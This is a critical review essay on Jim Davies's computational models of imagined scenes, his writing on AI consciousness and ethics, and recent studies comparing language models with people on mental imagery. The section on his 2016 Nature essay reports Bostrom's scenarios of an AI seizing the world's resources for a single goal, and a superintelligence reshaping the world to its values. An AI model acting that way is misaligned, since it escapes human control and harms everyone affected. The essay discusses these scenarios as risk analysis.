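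The 2018 paper also presents evidence that people make an imagined scene coherent serially, one step at a time, but the laboratory's own work makes it hard to draw that conclusion from a program's performance. Vertolli and Davies (2014) had already described Coherence Net, a successor to Coherencer that borrows ideas from neural networks and from programs that evolve their solutions. Coherence Net is parallel overall and serial only locally, and it recovered coherent parts of the original images more accurately than Coherencer did. If Coherencer's slightly better performance than Thagard's model is evidence for a serial mind, Coherence Net's better performance than Coherencer should be evidence against a purely serial one. Neither result probably reveals much about the mind, because an engineer can always look for a method that scores higher than people would.

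### What do people's imagined scenes contain?

The obvious way to check SOILIE is to ask people what they imagine. For *A Descriptive Analysis of Imagination Content* (Abou-Alwan, Brown and colleagues, 2025), Davies and three students gave 23 undergraduates five scene prompts, such as "food court" and "office", and had them describe what came to mind. Colour was present in 96% of the imaginings, objects relevant to the scene in 83%, and movement in 64%. Participants described half of their imaginings as realistic. Only 35% were from a first-person perspective, while 30% were three-dimensional, 10% two-dimensional and 8% cartoon-like.

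The high figure for relevant objects fits the idea that people fill a scene with things that usually go together, but it would fit almost any other theory too, since people asked to imagine an office would be expected to include mostly office things. A sharper test would use ambiguous words like "mouse" and compare the objects people name with those that top-n, Coherencer and Thagard's model choose. SOILIE differs more clearly from people on movement, because its collages are still and nearly two-thirds of the imaginings included movement. Abou-Alwan and colleagues call their percentages initial estimates, which seems right for a sample of 23 students.

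People's imaginings can also be vague in a way that these programs' scenes can't. Someone can imagine a red car without imagining a particular shade, but a collage has to have some shade, and Visuo's final output is always a single number. Riley and Davies's (2023) theory in *Vividness as the Similarity Between Generated Imagery and an Internal Model* allows for this vagueness by representing an imagined colour as a region in a space of possible colours. "Red" is a large region, "dark red" is a smaller one inside it, and "brick red" is smaller still.

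Psychologists usually define vividness by how closely an image resembles seeing, especially in clarity and detail. Following the philosopher Amy Kind, Riley and Davies object that an imagined plain white wall can be as vivid as a chequered one despite having less detail. They propose that an image is vivid to the extent that it matches the person's internal model, meaning what they believe and expect the thing to look like. To calculate the vividness of a colour, they find the region most similar to the imagined colour and divide the similarity by the region's size. They then average over an object's properties, and over the objects in a scene, giving more weight to the most important ones.

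The formula doesn't quite capture the definition. Suppose someone means to imagine a brick-red brick but pictures a very precise blood-red one instead. The image doesn't match the model, so it should be less vivid. But the formula compares the colour with every known region and takes the best match, which is blood red, so the wrong colour scores highly. Riley and Davies describe a separate process in which the brain notices and corrects such mismatches, but the mismatch doesn't affect the score.

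Riley and Davies tried to satisfy both sides of the old argument between Kosslyn and Pylyshyn with an image format whose symbols can encode any position in continuous space. To demonstrate it, they encoded eight-by-eight-pixel images of handwritten digits and recovered pictures close to the originals. They left the vividness calculations for later research.

The evidence that fits SOILIE least well comes from outside the laboratory. In their 2025 paper *Blind spots in the mind's eye*, Arslan and Kominsky asked 38 people to imagine a short scene as vividly as they could. In the scene, a brown cow is lying in a country road, the street lights and the moon are not out, and a truck with its headlights off easily avoids the cow. Participants then reported whether they had pictured each of nine features, such as the type of truck and the driver's clothes. On average they had pictured 54% of them,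 and nobody had pictured all nine.

In further experiments, Arslan and Kominsky put spatial contradictions into their stories. In one, the sun shines into a man's eyes through one window while a cat at the opposite window casts a shadow into the room. Only 2 of 15 people noticed the contradiction. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain this, because in a follow-up, 18 of the 20 people who answered every memory question correctly still missed it or failed to point it out. A map of the location didn't help. More participants caught a more obvious contradiction, about the positions of a couch and a window, but still fewer than half. Arslan and Kominsky suggest that a mental image may often be a set of loosely connected patches that only seems to form a whole, though they caution that they used few stories.

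Sparse images fit SOILIE, which puts only five labels in a scene. Davies wrote that an imagined birthday party turns out to be less complete than it seemed once you look around it. The missed contradictions are harder to reconcile with Coherencer, which checks every pair of labels before it accepts a scene. Davies could fairly reply that Coherencer checks whether things belong together, not where they are, and that a person could overlook a second sun without putting a keyboard beside a rat. If so, Coherencer explains only a small part of what makes a scene coherent, and people may not manage the rest very well.

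The cow story also suggests a better test of the theory. The scene takes place in daylight, which is why the driver can see the cow, but about half of the participants imagined night. Street lights, headlights and the moon are usually associated with darkness, even when a sentence says they are off or absent. A program that chose the time of day by co-occurrence would probably make the same mistake.

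## What has Davies said AI can and cannot do, and how far does it rest on his models?

Davies based his early public claims about AI directly on his laboratory's programs. Since 2016 he has talked mostly about consciousness and danger, which those programs don't model. When he returned to the question of whether AI can imagine, he was judging other people's systems.

### Early forecasts

In his 2010 talk, Davies predicted that work like his would lead to automatic illustration, computer-designed film sets and diagrams for teaching. He said programs might create entire movies in the far future, and told the audience to call him back in 20 years for a progress report.

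He also expected the work to help computers recognise objects. His student Cesar Astudillo had built a website, the "image oracle", that took a word and listed what else an image was likely to contain. For "computer", it gave a 28% chance of a screen and less than a 1% chance of sky. A vision program that found a patch of sky beside a keyboard could use these figures to guess that the patch was a picture on a screen.

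He made a bolder claim about Visuo in CUSJC's *Mapping the imagination*, an early article from Carleton's journalism school, saying "we think that this program works the same way the human mind does." He added that the laboratory now had to bring people in to see whether they behaved like the program. His claim was therefore a hypothesis, though readers could easily have mistaken it for a finding. Gagné and Davies still hadn't made that comparison when they published Visuo in 2013.

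The same article quotes Paul Thagard, whose theory of coherence the laboratory later tested against its own. He saw no reason why the project couldn't succeed, but he didn't think computers could yet move one remembered image on top of another, as he could when he pictured Justin Bieber sitting on Lady Gaga's shoulders.

Thagard had found a real weakness in the laboratory's approach. A program that fills scenes with things that usually appear together has no basis for putting Bieber on anyone's shoulders, and Coherencer would probably reject the pair as a bad match. In 2022, as Davies recounted in Nautilus' *How AI Can Prompt Your Inner Artist* (2023), programs appeared that could turn almost any typed description into a picture. His forecast of automatic illustration had come true years early. But these programs start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, whereas he had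 planned to look up labels and stitch together pieces of photographs, so their success doesn't support his method.

### Danger without consciousness

In *Program good ethics into artificial intelligence*, an essay in Nature, Davies (2016) argued that people who fear the moment a machine "wakes up" are worrying about the wrong thing. They assume that something as complicated as taking over the world needs conscious thought, but people perceive scenes and form sentences unconsciously. Even if human intelligence depends on consciousness, a program's might not.

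On this view, the danger comes from an AI's goals. Davies took his examples from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In one, an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips seizes the world's resources to do it, and in another, an AI uses up all the matter on Earth calculating the digits of pi. Davies suggested that a conscious AI might even be safer, because people who feel what others are feeling are less inclined to harm them.

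Seeing and speaking are weak evidence about planning because they are fast, well-practised skills, whereas a takeover would require many new steps. Davies gave a better example in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Paige Leacey, *E36. Could Your Earliest Memories Be A Lie?* He said that a person can't learn calculus unconsciously but a computer can. This assumes that the computer isn't conscious, and he has said elsewhere that nobody knows whether that's true. His main conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption, because an AI whose only goal was paper clips would be dangerous whether or not it was conscious.

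The Nature essay doesn't mention his models. Coherencer is very little evidence about whether a machine could plan a takeover, because all it does is pick five labels for a scene. A reader could still infer a connection, since Davies believes that people choose the contents of an imagined scene outside awareness, and Coherencer is a theory of how they do it.

Davies also proposed that someone fund a team of ethics-minded programmers and researchers to build a friendly superintelligent AI before anyone built a malicious one. With such a team, he wrote, "we might get lucky." He thought the first superintelligent AI might be the only one ever built, because it could improve itself and reshape the world to suit its values.

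One problem is that this team would be joining the race, so its rivals might speed up and the team itself would be under pressure to skip safety tests. It would also have to decide which ethics to program in, and Davies has since written that ethicists still disagree about many fundamental issues after thousands of years. If humanity gets only one attempt, relying on luck seems a good reason to wait. Davies could answer that the race is already under way, so if careful people hold back, careless ones will win. That is a serious reply, but it works only if the careful team knows how to make its AI friendly.

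Another objection, made in a Comment article in the same issue of Nature, is that attention to extreme future risks can distract people from the harm AI already does. Davies mentions the article in his essay but doesn't answer it.

### Should anyone build conscious software?

Davies (2021), in *Consciousness, Machines, and Ethics*, asked what three leading theories of consciousness imply about machines. According to global workspace theory, a thought is conscious when the mind broadcasts it widely instead of keeping it in one local process. Davies thought an undergraduate could build a program with that structure for a course assignment. According to higher-order thought theory, a person is conscious of a microwave's beep when they have a further thought that they are hearing it. He thought he could write a program with thoughts like that in an afternoon. In integrated information theory,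 consciousness depends only on the hardware, and the theory implies that today's ordinary computers are unconscious whatever software they run.

Depending on which theory is right, some very simple programs may already be conscious, or no ordinary computer ever will be. Davies reported that about 36% of consciousness researchers in a recent survey found global workspace theory, the most popular of the three, promising. A year later he gave the figure as 58%. Even 58% is far from a consensus, and he concluded that nobody should be confident either way.

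He turned this into advice in *We Shouldn't Try to Make Conscious Software—Until We Should* (Scientific American, 2022). Most ethicists think that a being matters morally if it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, which is why it is wrong to kick a dog but not a chair. If software could have such experiences, its makers would have duties to it, but it is unclear whether they would owe those duties to the computer, the code, or each separate run of the code. If each run counts, switching one off might be like killing it. Programmers develop software by running it over and over, so they might have to keep every faulty test version going indefinitely.

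Davies concluded that people should avoid making conscious machines if they can. He then gave an argument for making them. If a small computer could be happier than a euphoric human while using no more energy than a light bulb, then on some ethical views humanity should turn all the matter it can reach into such machines.

On this subject Davies does draw on the method of his work, though not its results. He thinks computer modelling is a valuable way to test psychological theories. In the 2021 paper he suggested that people may not be able to understand conscious machines without trying to build some, just as engineers would have struggled to learn to build large bridges without experimenting. That makes his advice hard to follow, because researchers would have to risk trying to build conscious machines to find out how to do it safely.

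Davies told Leacey that he is a functionalist and compared the mind to *Hamlet*, which is the same play on paper, in a computer file or in an actor's memory. So he can't easily say, as some philosophers could, that a simulated pain hurts no one, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. It seems to follow from his view, though he didn't say so, that a sufficiently accurate model of suffering would suffer.

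In *Toward an Ethical Theory of Consciousness for AI*, Silk (2022) replied to the Scientific American essay, arguing that pain matters in animals because of what it does for them. An animal that steps on something hot feels pain, moves away and learns to avoid it. An AI did not evolve under such pressures, so even if it were conscious, its experiences might not have the same moral importance. He also worried that looking for a hidden "I" in machines would distract people from what they owe animals and other humans.

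The evolutionary argument is unconvincing because, although it explains why dogs feel pain, a dog's pain would still matter if it were useless to the dog. Silk's practical worry is stronger. Without an agreed test for consciousness, people could spend a great deal protecting software that feels nothing. Davies shares some of this caution. In 2026 he still thought that conscious software was possible and that trying to make it was a very bad idea, but he had little confidence in his own theory.

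He has often returned to these subjects in public. Carleton University's *Jim Davies speaks about the movie A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2022) announced a podcast about whether AIs can be conscious and whether people can love machines. According to the university, he interviewed the author Darren McKee in January 2024 about the possible threat advanced AI poses to civilisation.

### Artists and image generators

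Davies had made hundreds of pictures with image generators by the time he wrote the 2023 Nautilus essay. He had once painted a series based on the video game Pac-Man, and was proud enough of it to sell most of the paintings. Then he asked Midjourney, one of the generators, for a "demonic Pac-Man". In under a minute it gave him four images that he thought were probably better than anything he would ever make.

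Davies described two differences between these programs and human artists. People usually begin with a general idea of a picture's contents and viewpoint, then work out the details, while the programs begin with noise. People also draw on their own lives in their art, which the programs can't do because they have no lives.

Davies doubted that either difference matters much to someone looking at the picture. His best example was AARON, an early art program by the painter Harold Cohen. Cohen gave it rules about anatomy, plants, composition and colour, but none about psychology. Viewers still saw feelings and relationships in the people it painted. Viewers can therefore supply meaning that the maker didn't put there, but they may still care whether the maker meant something. Davies quoted the film director Guillermo del Toro, who cares very much, though Davies prefers to know nothing about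 the artist.

In the same essay, Davies sympathised with illustrators who were losing work, but expected cheap images to enrich the art world, as cheap cameras had given people many more photographs. Fully illustrating a novel can cost up to $10,000, so most novels have no pictures, and image generators could change that. This argument is economic and does not rest on his models.

Davies mentioned his work on modelling the mind but cited no results from it. His account of artists does fit SOILIE, though he didn't make the comparison. SOILIE chooses a scene's contents first, which makes it more like a human artist than Midjourney is, even though Midjourney's pictures are much better.

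### Does AI imagine?

When Leacey asked about this in 2026, Davies first said that language models "definitely imagine now", then that it depends on the definition. He distinguished planning from improvising, and said that the more people work out in their heads before acting, the more imagination they are using. He said Salvador Dalí typically made 700 sketches before starting a painting, while a freestyle rapper may be thinking only a line ahead.

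By this standard, he said, image generators don't imagine. They start with information about what elements a picture will have, but no image of it. Early language models didn't imagine either, because they only produced the next word. Davies credited the best current models with a little imagination, because they write an answer, check it against what the user wanted, and edit or replace it before showing anything.

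He supported this with his 20 years of stage improvisation and didn't mention his programs. The standard conflicts with what he said earlier in the interview, when he described imagination as recombining pieces of memory and said that image generators do the same when asked for something like a dolphin in a dress. By that definition, they do imagine. An image generator that starts from noise also changes its picture many times before anyone sees it. If hidden drafts of an essay count, hidden drafts of a picture should arguably count too. Davies could reply that the language model judges its draft and may throw it away, while the image generator just keeps refining. But that would make the standard judging a draft instead of having a picture in advance.

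Davies didn't apply the same standard to SOILIE, which would meet it only in part. Like the image generators, SOILIE fails because it has no picture in advance, only a list of labels. But Coherencer drafts and revises that list, much as the language models do with their answers.

In *Can AI imagine?*, the philosopher Michael Stuart gives the broader arguments for and against AI imagination. Supporters can point to programs that do particular kinds of imagining. Image generators fill in parts of a scene from past examples, and the game-playing program DreamerV3 plays out possible moves before choosing one. Sceptics reply that real imagination also needs intentions, agency and interaction with the world. Supporters answer that a program with cameras and choices to make has working equivalents of these. Stuart thinks the two sides will never agree, because people value different things about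 imagination and define it accordingly.

He may be right about the word, but people who define it differently can still agree on what a program does. For example, DreamerV3 tries out actions before taking them, which Davies told Leacey is the great evolutionary advantage of imagination. Experiments can help answer the separate question of whether a program does this the way a person does.

### Language models and mental images

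McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave people and language models a task that many psychologists thought required pictures in the head. In one item, you imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. McCarty and Morales took 12 items from a 1989 study and wrote 48 new ones, which were very unlikely to be in the models' training data. A hundred people each listened to 15 items and answered without drawing. Other participants and the researchers rated how well each answer fitted the final shape, on a scale from 1 to 5.

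| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating images at each step | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 (open-weight) | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 clearly beat the human average. o3's smaller lead misses the strict threshold McCarty and Morales set to correct for multiple comparisons. These results overturn Thagard's old doubt, at least for simple shapes, because the best models can rearrange remembered parts and recognise the result.

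GPT-5 did much better when it reasoned for longer, which fits Davies's view that working through an answer before giving it is different from just producing the next word. But o3 did worse when it made pictures. That result fits poorly with the idea that imagining requires having a picture first, and better with Galatea, which works from descriptions alone. These connections are inferences, since McCarty and Morales didn't test Davies's ideas.

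A high score doesn't show that a model works the way people do, or even that a person is using mental pictures. One participant reported having no mental imagery but got the fifth-highest score of the hundred. People also gave some version of "I don't know" 54 times, which the models never did.

In *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, Ranjan and Odegaard (2025) looked directly for human-like organisation. They used two questionnaires that ask people how vividly they can imagine things like a rising sun or the smell of burning wood. Their samples from Florida, Poland and London totalled 2,743 people. They also had six open-weight language models fill in the questionnaires while playing many characters.

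For each group, they built a network that linked two items if their vividness ratings tended to rise and fall together, after allowing for all the other items. They then compared how central each item was in different groups' networks. Between human groups, the median correlation was 0.66 on the questionnaire about visual scenes and 0.76 on the one about seven kinds of sensation. Between models and humans, it was 0.13 and 0.09, respectively. Items in the human networks clustered almost perfectly by type of sensation and more loosely by scene, while most of the models' networks were a single cluster.

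The gap is probably smaller than those medians suggest, because some of the human groups overlapped, which raises the correlations between them. The correlation was 0.60 between the separate samples from Florida and Poland, and 0.43 between Florida and London. The best match between a model and a human group was 0.55.

The models' instructions may also help explain the single clusters. In some runs Ranjan and Odegaard told a model that it had no mental imagery, and in others that its imagery was extremely vivid. Instructions like these push all the ratings in a run up or down together. Ranjan and Odegaard also left out the strongest models. In McCarty and Morales's study, the open-weight models did far worse than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, so the failure Ranjan and Odegaard found may not extend to the best systems.

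Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that the human networks reflect memories built up through bodily experience, which training on text can't reproduce. Davies had made a similar point about image generators in 2023, writing that they have no lives to draw on. If this lack of lived experience keeps AI from imagining as people do, the same limit applies to SOILIE, because its memory consists of other people's labelled pictures.
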